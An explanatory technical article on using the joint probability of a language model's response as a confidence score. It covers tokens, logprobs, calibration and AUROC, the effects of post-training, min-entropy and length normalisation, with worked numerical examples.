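# Joint sequence probability as a confidence score for language models, and the access it requires

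## How a language model gives a whole response a probability

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one piece, adds it to the text so far, and repeats until the response ends. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen pieces gives the joint sequence probability of the whole response, or joint probability for short. This is the probability that the model would produce exactly that response to that prompt.

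Researchers and developers widely use the joint probability, or a variant of it, to score a model's confidence in a response. One reason is that it takes almost no extra computation, since the model already computes every factor when it writes the response. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call it the only confidence signal that "exists by construction", because any other signal has to be elicited from the model or interpreted. Whether the joint probability really measures confidence is a harder question than how to compute it.

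### Tokens and the distribution over the next one

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words, and every model has a fixed vocabulary of them. A common way to build the vocabulary is byte pair encoding, which *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) describes. It starts with single characters, finds the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols in a large body of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new symbol, and repeats. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists vocabularies of 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek-3.2, 151,643 for Qwen-3 and 262,144 for Gemma-3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 201,088, including special tokens for the layout of a chat.

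Whole words and word fragments can both be candidates for the same position in a response. In an example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide for programmers, a model had to label a headline about a mayor's transport plans, and the two most probable first tokens were "Politics" and the fragment "Polit".

At each step the network outputs one number for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

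$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The results are all positive and sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution over the next token. The probability of each token in the response is its entry in this distribution, conditional on the prompt and all the tokens before it.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives probability 0.50 to the token "Can", the first half of "Canberra", 0.40 to "The", and 0.10 to a single third token. (All figures for this prompt, here and below, are invented for illustration.) A setting called temperature can reshape this distribution. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes dividing the network's outputs, called logits, by a positive constant T before applying the softmax. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02; at T = 2 they become 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19. Low temperatures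 favour the most likely token, and high temperatures make the probabilities more equal. T = 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, and the joint probability is normally calculated from that distribution.

The remaining step is to choose a token. One option is sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce text generation this way. The simplest option is greedy decoding, which Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, define as always taking the most probable token. Programmers select it by setting the temperature to 0, which is a convention because the actual formula divides by the temperature. Experiments on confidence often use both methods. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, generated one greedy run per task to be scored and sampled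 three more at temperature 0.7 to measure how far they agreed with it.

### The product over tokens

The joint probability follows from an elementary rule. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. For a response of two tokens this gives p(y₁, y₂ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁), where x is the prompt. A third token multiplies the result by p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂), and so on to the end:

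$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the response, ending with a special token that marks the end, and y with the subscript "<t" means all tokens before position t. This is the chain rule of probability. It is exact, and it does not treat the tokens as independent, because each factor is conditioned on everything before its token. For example, the fragment "berra" is very unlikely at the start of a response but nearly certain after "Can".

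Now let the model answer the question about Australia in two ways.

| Response | Token probabilities, in order | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Can 0.50, berra 0.99, end 0.90 | 0.446 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | The 0.40, capital 0.95, of 0.90, Australia 0.98, is 0.99, Can 0.92, berra 0.99, full stop 0.95, end 0.97 | 0.278 |

The token "Can" appears in both rows with different probabilities, 0.50 at the start of a response and 0.92 after "The capital of Australia is", because the text before it differs. The last column can also be read as frequencies. Of 1,000 responses sampled at temperature 1, about 446 would be "Canberra" alone, about 278 would be the full sentence, and the other 276 or so would be something else, such as "Canberra" with a full stop. The joint probability therefore measures how often the model would write this string, and any conclusion about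 whether Canberra is the capital needs a further argument.

Greedy decoding produces the short response here because "Can", "berra" and the end token are each the most probable token at their step. The short response is also the more probable of the two, but greedy decoding doesn't guarantee that. If the probability of its end token were 0.50 instead of 0.90, its product would drop to 0.248. Greedy decoding would still write "Canberra" as long as no other token were more probable than the end token at that point, even though the full sentence, at 0.278, would now be more probable. The maximum sequence probability, meaning the probability of the most probable response the model could give, is therefore hard to establish, since a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens allows about 8 × 10¹⁵ sequences of just three tokens. The term is also used more loosely. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which presents a software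 library of confidence and uncertainty scores, lists "maximum sequence probability" among the scores that need only a single response from the model.

### Why programs add logprobs

Programs usually add logprobs, the natural logarithms of the token probabilities, instead of multiplying the probabilities. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a program that needs the probability itself can exponentiate the sum and get the same result. The sum is about −0.81 for "Canberra", or a probability of 0.446, and about −1.28 for the full sentence, or a probability of 0.278. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and every other logprob is negative.

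Jurafsky, in lecture slides on older models that count word pairs, gives two reasons for adding logprobs instead of multiplying probabilities. Adding is faster, and it avoids underflow, which occurs when a number is too small for the computer to store and turns into zero. Underflow can happen even when a model is confident. If each token in a 1,000-token response has a probability of 0.9, the joint probability is roughly 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, too small for the common 32-bit number format, but the sum of the logprobs is −105.4, which the format can easily store. Logprob sums can therefore rank two long responses even when both joint probabilities would underflow to zero.

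That figure also shows how quickly the product shrinks as a response grows. CVS Health's *Sequence Probability*, a documentation page for a software library that computes the score, notes that the score ranges from 0 to 1 but is typically very small for longer sequences. A common remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead of their product, but this length-normalised score has its own problems.

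### The end token

The end token is easy to forget because readers never see it. Without it, the product for the short response is 0.50 × 0.99 = 0.495, which is the probability that the response begins with "Canberra", whether it stops there or continues. Multiplying by 0.90, the probability of stopping, gives the probability of the exact response. A response cut off by a length limit has no end token, so its product is only the probability that a response begins with that text.

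The probabilities of all possible responses should sum to 1. Without end tokens they sum to far more, because the probability of every response that begins with "Canberra is the capital" is counted both for that string and for "Canberra". *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023) states that a model that writes token by token needs the end token to define a valid distribution over strings.

Even with an end token, the joint probabilities of all finite responses can sum to less than 1. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a toy model with the letters a and b. At each step the model writes "a" with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.1, and otherwise writes "b", after which it can write only more b's. Its finite strings have a total probability of one third, and the rest goes to strings that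 never end. Du and colleagues also prove that the probabilities of all finite responses do sum to 1 for transformers, the network design behind today's large language models.

Sources differ in how they treat the end marker. Jurafsky's slides include it as the last factor in the probability of the sentence "I want english food". The formulas in *LM-Polygraph* and in Bakman, Tao and colleagues' *MARS* (2024) run over the output tokens without mentioning an end marker, so the programmer must decide whether to count it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), which uses average logprobs to gauge a model's certainty, drops control tokens, including end markers, when their logprob is exactly zero. Removing such a token leaves a joint probability unchanged, because its factor is 1, but shifts an average over tokens. When a short answer has an uncertain ending, counting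 the end marker does change the joint probability, for example from 0.495 to 0.446.

### Scoring a text that the model did not write

The chain rule applies to any text, whether or not the model generated it. A user can append the text to the prompt, run the network over the whole sequence, and look up the model's probability for each appended token given the tokens before it. A transformer can do this in a single pass because all the tokens are known from the start. For example, one could score "Sydney" as an answer to the question about Australia, or score one model's response with a second model.

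Jurafsky and Martin use this to turn a language model into a classifier. They give the model a sentence followed by "The sentiment of the sentence is", then compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The more probable word becomes the label, and the model generates no text.

A more elaborate use appears in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026). It scores the same answer twice, once after the real prompt and once after a prompt without content, and subtracts the second log-probability from the first:

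$$C(x, \hat{y}) = \log p(\hat{y} \mid x) - \log p(\hat{y} \mid x_{\text{null}})$$

Some answers consist of common words and get a fairly high probability after almost any prompt. The subtraction corrects for this by measuring how much this particular question raised the probability of the answer. The result is a difference of logarithms, not a probability, so the same work converts its scores into probabilities in a further step.

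### What a confidence score is for

People want a confidence score so that they can treat some responses differently from others. The most cautious option is for the system to abstain from answering when the score is low. Another is to hand the case over, as in the example of automated diagnosis that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, where control should pass to human doctors when the network's confidence is low. *LM-Polygraph* considers the same arrangement for language models, with rejected queries going either to a person or to a more capable model. In software agents, which act on a user's behalf, the score can determine whether the agent proceeds, asks the user or stops.

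In an example from OpenAI's guide, a model sorts headlines into Technology, Politics, Sports and Art. For "Tennis Champion Showcases Hidden Talents in Symphony Orchestra Debut", it gave Art a probability of 97.23% and Sports 1.39%. For two plainer headlines, the top category got practically 100%. The guide suggests tagging headlines above some threshold automatically and sending the rest to manual review. It also mentions ranking several candidate outputs by their joint probability and keeping the best, which requires no threshold.

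In a second example from the guide, the model received an encyclopedia article on the mathematician Ada Lovelace and had to say whether it contained enough information to answer a given question in full. The article only partly covers one question, about the concepts Lovelace built with Charles Babbage, but the model answered "True" with a probability of 99.59%. OpenAI notes that this number measures certainty in the classification, not whether the classification is correct. Anyone who wants to rely on such a score has to check it against correct and incorrect answers, for two different properties.

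### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often responses with that score are correct. In an example from Guo and colleagues, 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. For the joint probability to be calibrated, about 45% of responses that score near 0.446 would have to be correct, and about 28% of those near 0.278. One correct answer about Canberra can't show whether this holds, because calibration can only be measured over many responses.

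The usual measure of the departure from calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the responses into M groups (bins) by score, compares the average score in each group with the share of correct responses, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Bₘ is the set of responses in group m, N is the total number of responses, acc is the share of a group's responses that are correct, and conf is the group's average score. Suppose one group has 60 responses with an average score of 0.9, and 45 of them (75%) are correct. The gap is 0.15, and the score is overconfident. The other group has 40 responses with an average score of 0.3, and 14 of them (35%) are correct. The gap is 0.05, and the score is underconfident. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. A lower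 ECE is better, and 0 is perfect.

The ECE depends on how the responses are grouped. If all 100 responses go into one group, the average score is 0.66 and 59% are correct, so the ECE falls to 0.07 although no score has changed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers seldom justify how they group responses. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) avoids the choice by using a smoothed version of the ECE.

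A deeper limitation is that a calibrated score can still be useless. If all 100 responses get the score 0.59, the ECE is exactly 0, but the score doesn't help identify the 41 wrong ones.

### Ranking correct above incorrect

The constant score cannot separate correct from incorrect responses. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score does this. It is the probability that a random correct response has a higher score than a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

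Suppose three correct responses score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two incorrect ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The correct response has the higher score in five of the six possible correct-incorrect pairs, all but 0.3 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Dividing all five scores by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.83, because no pair changes its order. But the new scores are far too low as probabilities, since none is above 0.09 and 60% of the responses are correct. The constant score from before has the opposite problem. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because every pair is a tie. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both measures because of this case.

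Researchers disagree about whether ranking or calibration matters more. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) use only AUROC in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, because the scores they study may rank responses well even if their numerical scale is off. Bouchard and Chauhan also use AUROC as their main measure, but report ECE as well. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't measure whether the scores' numerical values are meaningful.

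Whether a confidence score must be an accurate probability or only rank cases correctly seems to depend on its use. A ranking is enough to send the least certain tenth of cases to a person, but deciding whether to answer a single case requires an accurate probability. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above 0.9. A score above 0.9 would then lead to the wrong decision if the true probability were 0.75.

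Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Given enough examples with known answers, one can fit a curve that maps raw scores to observed frequencies. Guo and colleagues found that a single fitted temperature was often enough for classifiers. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* applies a fitted curve to each model's raw scores before combining them. A curve that only rises keeps the responses in the same order, so it can lower the ECE but cannot improve the AUROC. A poor AUROC is therefore a more serious problem for a raw joint probability than a poor ECE.

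Both measures require each response to be judged correct or incorrect. The correctness function is the rule or grader that makes this judgment. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list the established ones: an exact match with a reference answer for factual questions, unit tests for code, and a verified final result for mathematics. The choice of correctness function can matter as much as the score. If the reference answer is "Canberra", a strict exact match accepts the short response and rejects the full sentence, though both name the right city.

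### Which numbers the user can see

The joint probability is a white-box score because computing it requires numbers from inside the model, in this case the token probabilities. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can read these directly. With logprob access, a commercial service returns the text and the logprobs of its tokens but does not release the model's weights. With text-only access, which is black-box access in the strict sense, the service returns only the text, so the user cannot compute the joint probability.

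## Why the probability of a response might show whether it is correct

The joint probability measures how often a model would write a string, whether or not the string is true. A model trained only on fairy tales would also have exact joint probabilities, and many of its most probable strings would be false. Reading the joint probability as confidence therefore takes an argument, which has three premises:

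1. The model's probabilities are calibrated, so they match how often its answers are right.
2. The probability of the string stands for the probability of the answer that the string expresses.
3. The response one scores is the most probable response the model could give.

If all three conditions hold, a response with a joint probability of 0.8 has about an 80% chance of being correct. Ranking responses requires less, because the probabilities do not need to be calibrated.

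The premise about the most probable response matters because most evidence on calibration concerns a model's top answer, and because a low score for any other string is ambiguous. If random sampling produced "Canberra, of course!" for the question about Australia, with a joint probability of 0.01, the low score would reflect the unusual wording, and the model might still assign nearly all its probability to responses that name Canberra.

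### Why pretraining favours calibration

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. A model with no further training is called a base model. Pretraining minimises the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Summed over a whole text, the log loss is minus the logarithm of the text's joint probability.

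Suppose that at some kind of point in the text, one continuation follows with frequency q and another with frequency 1 − q. If the model gives the first a probability of p, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The average loss is smallest when p equals q. For q = 0.6, it is 0.673 at p = 0.6, 0.696 at p = 0.7 and 1.848 at p = 0.99. Extreme overconfidence raises the average loss far more than slight overconfidence does, because the loss grows without limit as the probability of the actual continuation approaches zero. Lowering the loss therefore moves the model's probabilities towards the observed frequencies.

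### From lettered options to free answers

The early evidence came from multiple-choice questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They labelled the options with letters and measured the probability that the model gave each letter as the answer. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, and calibration improved with model size and with example questions in the prompt. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

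Kadavath and colleagues thought it crucial to show the model the options before it chooses. Otherwise, probability would be split between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", although both name the same man. With lettered options, the whole answer is a single token, so the probability of the string is also the probability of the answer.

Even in this favourable format, the same score can correspond to different levels of accuracy in different models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared two OpenAI models on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers with a similar probability from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, were right only 55% of the time.

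*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from log loss to free answers, which can be many tokens long and worded in many ways. It groups responses with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", into one class, and defines the model's confidence as the total probability of the most likely class. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on some set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Lowering the probability of every response in the most likely class whenever the confidence is 70% would then reduce the log loss. Pretraining reduces log loss, so a finished base model should have few such easy reductions left.

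Only part of this argument has a full proof. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over its answer classes if and only if no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy for the network to learn. They argue that an adjustment should be easy to learn if the network can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will divide among the classes. A network can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of France, but much less plausibly when a problem takes many steps of working, so they expect calibration to suffer when a model reasons before it answers.

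They tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. For each question, they sampled 50 responses at temperature 1 and grouped them by answer. Nearly all base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters. They also trained small add-ons, using school mathematics problems, to predict a base model's distribution of answers directly from the question. Where the add-on succeeded, the model also tended to be well calibrated, as the theory implies.

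Image classifiers, by contrast, are sometimes severely overconfident, although they too are usually trained on log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. Developers of language models monitor the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while those training classifiers care about the error rate and often continue after the held-out loss has started to rise.

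These results support the premise that probabilities match accuracy for answers, but not for individual strings. The probability of an answer is the sum of the joint probabilities of all its wordings, so no single wording can be more probable than the answer it expresses. In the Canberra example, the two listed responses together give the answer a probability of at least 0.724, although neither has a joint probability above 0.446. A base model can therefore be calibrated about answers while the joint probabilities of its responses are lower than the rate at which those responses are correct.

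### What post-training does to calibration

Most people use models that have also had post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that earn a reward, for example because human raters prefer them or they pass an automated check.

A reward of this kind has a different optimum from the log loss. Suppose one answer is right 60% of the time and the only alternative is right 40% of the time, and the model receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gives the better answer with probability p, its average reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p. This is largest at p = 1, where the model always gives the same answer and is still wrong 40% of the time. Real post-training may not go this far, but the reward pushes the model in that direction. Sanz-Guerrero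 and von der Wense mention a related incentive in most benchmarks, which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise the score.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's probabilities against its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The two matched closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. Both versions of the model were about equally accurate on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tested, so post-training seems to have changed the probabilities much more than the number of right answers.

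Later studies separated the stages of post-training. The first is usually supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses. This stage still uses the log loss, so the theory gives no reason to expect much damage to calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, one with only supervised fine-tuning, and one also trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse responses. The version trained with preference optimisation was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

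*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for supervised fine-tuning. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, the open model Olmo2-7B had an ECE of 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.196 after preference optimisation and 0.212 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that every stage harms calibration. Different scores may explain part of the disagreement. Tan and colleagues used the plain average of the token probabilities, which predictable wording can raise even when the fact is uncertain, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues counted only the answers.

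The chat format may cause some of the damage. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier work had tested post-trained models only in that format, in which responses often open with words like "Certainly" or "Sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that these models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer presented as the user's. If so, an answer's joint probability depends partly on whether it is presented as the model's or the user's.

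### Recovering the base model's calibration

Some of the damage is reversible. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated but became fairly well calibrated on several tests after a simple change of temperature. Fitting a temperature normally requires questions with known answers. Tan and colleagues avoid this by having the post-trained model write the response and the base model score the same text. The table shows the ECE of both scores on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries.

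| Post-trained model | TriviaQA, own score | TriviaQA, base model's score | Natural Questions, own score | Natural Questions, base model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.453 | 0.246 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.556 | 0.316 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.440 | 0.230 |

The improvement is large, but the scores are still poorly calibrated on Natural Questions, with errors of 0.23 to 0.32. A temperature fitted to labelled answers gave errors of 0.05 to 0.13 on that set, but fitted temperatures transfer poorly. When Tan and colleagues fitted a temperature on one set of questions and used it on another, the ECE rose by 0.089 on average.

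Tan and colleagues also built a version that takes less compute because it doesn't run the whole base model. A single linear map converts the post-trained model's internal state into an approximation of the base model's, and the base model's last layer turns this into probabilities. This version's average ECE was 0.186, close to the full method's 0.164. They infer that post-training does not entirely erase the information needed for calibration.

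Both versions need access to the base model's internals, which rules out most closed commercial models. They also seem to fail on models that write out long reasoning. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) scored the output of five Qwen3 models using their base versions. The average AUROCs were between 0.34 and 0.51, so the scores ranked correct responses above incorrect ones no better than chance, and often worse.

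### Falsehoods learned with confidence

A perfectly trained base model is calibrated only to its training text. The frequency q in the log loss is how often a continuation appears in that text, whether or not it is true. If seven in ten of the relevant passages named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model would minimize its loss by giving Sydney a probability of 0.7. Pretraining therefore gives calibrated answers only to the extent that the text is accurate.

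The score is therefore less reliable when a mistake is widespread than when the model lacks knowledge. Nakkiran and colleagues tested base models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen because they were hard for earlier OpenAI models. The models were still well calibrated, meaning their confidence was low where their accuracy was low. But the researchers expect a different result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the training text favours wrong answers to them. A model can be confident and wrong on such questions without violating the theory.

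The format of the question also seems to matter. Kadavath and colleagues found their models well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the answer options were labelled with letters, possibly because this format resembles an exam, and printed answers to exam questions are usually correct. A question typed into a chat lacks that cue, so the result is little evidence that free-form answers are well calibrated.

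### Why the most probable response is the one to score

*LM-Polygraph* and other work had used the maximum sequence probability as a baseline without deriving it from a theory. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) derived it from proper scoring rules in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*.

A scoring rule takes a probability distribution and an outcome and returns a penalty. The rule is proper if no distribution gets a lower average penalty than the true distribution of the outcomes, as is the case for log loss. A proper scoring rule can also measure a model's uncertainty, as the average penalty the model's distribution gets on outcomes drawn from that same distribution. This average is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses.

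With the log loss, this average is the entropy of the model's responses, meaning the average of −log p(y | x) over everything it might write. Nobody can list all possible responses, so in practice one estimates the entropy from several samples. Aichberger and colleagues chose a simpler rule, the zero-one score. Its penalty is 0 if the outcome y′ is the most probable response under the distribution, and 1 otherwise:

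$$S_{0\text{-}1}(p, y') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y' = \arg\max_y p(y \mid x) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model writes its most probable response with probability max p(y | x). In all other cases the penalty is 1, so the average penalty is

$$1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)$$

For the question about Australia, the most probable response is "Canberra", with a probability of 0.446. The uncertainty is 0.554, which is the chance that another sampled response would be a different string.

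Aichberger and colleagues then replace this quantity with the negative logarithm of the maximum:

$$M = -\log \max_y p(y \mid x)$$

The two have different values but rank prompts in the same order. In information theory, M is called the min-entropy. It is at most the ordinary entropy, because the ordinary entropy is the average of −log p(y | x) over all responses and M is the smallest of the values being averaged. For "Canberra", M is 0.81.

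The derivation explains why to score the most probable response instead of a random one, and why a single response can be enough. It doesn't show that the probabilities are calibrated. The zero-one score is proper, but it depends only on which response is most probable. A distribution that gives that response a probability of 0.51 gets the same penalty, whatever the outcome, as one that gives it 0.99. Training must still make the probability match accuracy, and tests must confirm that it does.

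### Greedy decoding as an approximation

Since the true maximum is out of reach in practice, Aichberger and colleagues use the greedy response instead and add up its negative logprobs. They call the result G-NLL, for greedy negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \max_{y_t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it can miss the most probable response, and G-NLL is then too high. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most probable continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a response with joint probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The most probable response starts with B and has joint probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, but greedy decoding never reaches it. G-NLL is therefore 1.20, while the true min-entropy is 1.02. G-NLL can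 overstate the model's uncertainty as defined here but cannot understate it, because no greedy response can be more probable than the most probable one.

To see how often greedy decoding misses the most probable response, Aichberger and colleagues simulated small artificial models with vocabularies of 20 or 100 tokens and responses of two to four tokens, so that they could check every possible response. They shaped the distributions to resemble those of real language models, with a few probable tokens and many improbable ones. Greedy decoding found the most probable response in every setting except one, where beam search, which keeps several partial responses at once, found it with a width of two. Responses of four tokens are an easy test, though, because greedy decoding has many more chances to miss it in a real response of several hundred tokens.

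One can also sample several responses and keep the most probable. Aichberger and colleagues calculate that if the responses close to the maximum probability have a total probability of P, then (1/P) · ln(1/δ) samples at temperature 1 are enough to include one of them with probability 1 − δ. With P = 0.3, ten samples give a 95% chance. With P = 0.001, the same chance requires about 3,000. Sampling is therefore practical for short answers with few competing wordings, but impractical for long texts in which every string is improbable.

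A better search doesn't always lead to a better response. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, ran an exact search on a neural translation model. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. The probability of an empty translation is just the probability of the end token, whereas every word of a real translation makes the product smaller. The model was a specialised translator that predates chat assistants, so the figure does not carry over to current models. But it shows that the most probable response can be useless, and that greedy decoding sometimes gives a better response because it misses the most probable one.

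### Uncertainty about the model itself

The derivation starts from a larger quantity than the one it ends with. The training data do not determine a single correct model, since many different settings of the network's parameters would fit them about as well. Aichberger and colleagues therefore define total uncertainty as an average over all these possible models, weighted by how plausible the data make them. With the zero-one score it splits into two parts:

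$$\underbrace{1 - p(y^* \mid x)}_{\text{spread of the model's own outputs}} + \underbrace{p(y^* \mid x) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[p(\tilde{y}^* \mid x)\bigr]}_{\text{uncertainty about the model}}$$

Here p is the distribution of the model in use, y* is its most probable response, ỹ* is the most probable response of another plausible model, and 𝔼 is the weighted average over such models.

Suppose half of the plausible models have "Canberra" as their top response and the other half have "Sydney", which the model in use gives a probability of only 0.05. The average in the second part is then 0.5 × 0.446 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.248. Total uncertainty is 0.752, of which 0.554 comes from the spread of the model's own outputs and 0.198 from disagreement among models. A user who sees only the joint probability cannot determine how much uncertainty comes from that disagreement.

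Estimating the second part would require considering every possible setting of billions of parameters, so Aichberger and colleagues drop it, as earlier work usually had. The remaining part measures how much the outputs of the model in use vary. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) describes the same restriction in most work on detecting confabulations, which are statements that neither the training data nor the prompt supports. A model that makes up an answer may well make up a different one next time, and a low joint probability can reveal this.

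Falsehoods that the training data support are harder to detect. Models that learned the same error from the same text tend to agree on it, so even the dropped term would be small.

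## Why longer responses score lower, and how this is corrected

No token probability exceeds 1, so each additional token lowers the joint probability or leaves it unchanged. A longer response can therefore score lower even when its tokens are just as probable. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the joint probability is 0.90 for a response of 10 tokens, 0.37 for 100 tokens, and about 0.00004 for 1,000 tokens.

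Even 0.00004 is correct as the probability of an exact string, but whether it makes sense as a confidence score depends on what the extra tokens contain. The sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra." makes the same claim as "Canberra" alone, yet its joint probability is 0.278 instead of 0.446. The extra words lower the probability only because the model could have phrased the answer differently, so the lower confidence score is an error. But if a biography contains ten facts, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. When a single mistake makes a response incorrect, a response with more claims should get a lower score.

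How quality changes with length depends on the task. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured this relationship in open models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell clearly as solutions grew longer, probably because harder problems take more steps. On XSum, where the model summarises a news article in one sentence, longer summaries were slightly better. In translation, the source text largely determines the length, and the researchers conclude that quality hardly depends on it. But 45 of the 72 translation trends in their appendix are statistically significant, though they are mostly small and go in both directions.

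### Averaging over the tokens

The usual correction is the length-normalised sequence probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{1/n} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Ielanskyi and colleagues credit Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales with popularising this correction in 2020 as a way to compare uncertainty across responses of different lengths. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces a model's knowledge back to its training data, uses it to measure how strongly a model favours the correct answer.

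Perplexity is the reciprocal of the length-normalised probability. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a choice between two equally probable tokens at every step. Some papers, including *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, use "perplexity" to mean the logarithm of this value. Both versions rank responses exactly as the length-normalised probability does, with low perplexity meaning high confidence.

The table shows these scores for the two responses about Australia. It also includes the minimum token probability, which is the probability of the least likely token in each response.

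| Score | "Canberra" | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." |
|---|---|---|
| Joint probability | 0.446 | 0.278 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.764 | 0.868 |
| Perplexity (lower is more confident) | 1.31 | 1.15 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Averaging reverses the ranking, so the full sentence now scores higher, although both responses give the same answer. Most of its extra tokens raise the average because they are easy to predict from the words before them. For example, "Australia" has a probability of 0.98 after "The capital of".

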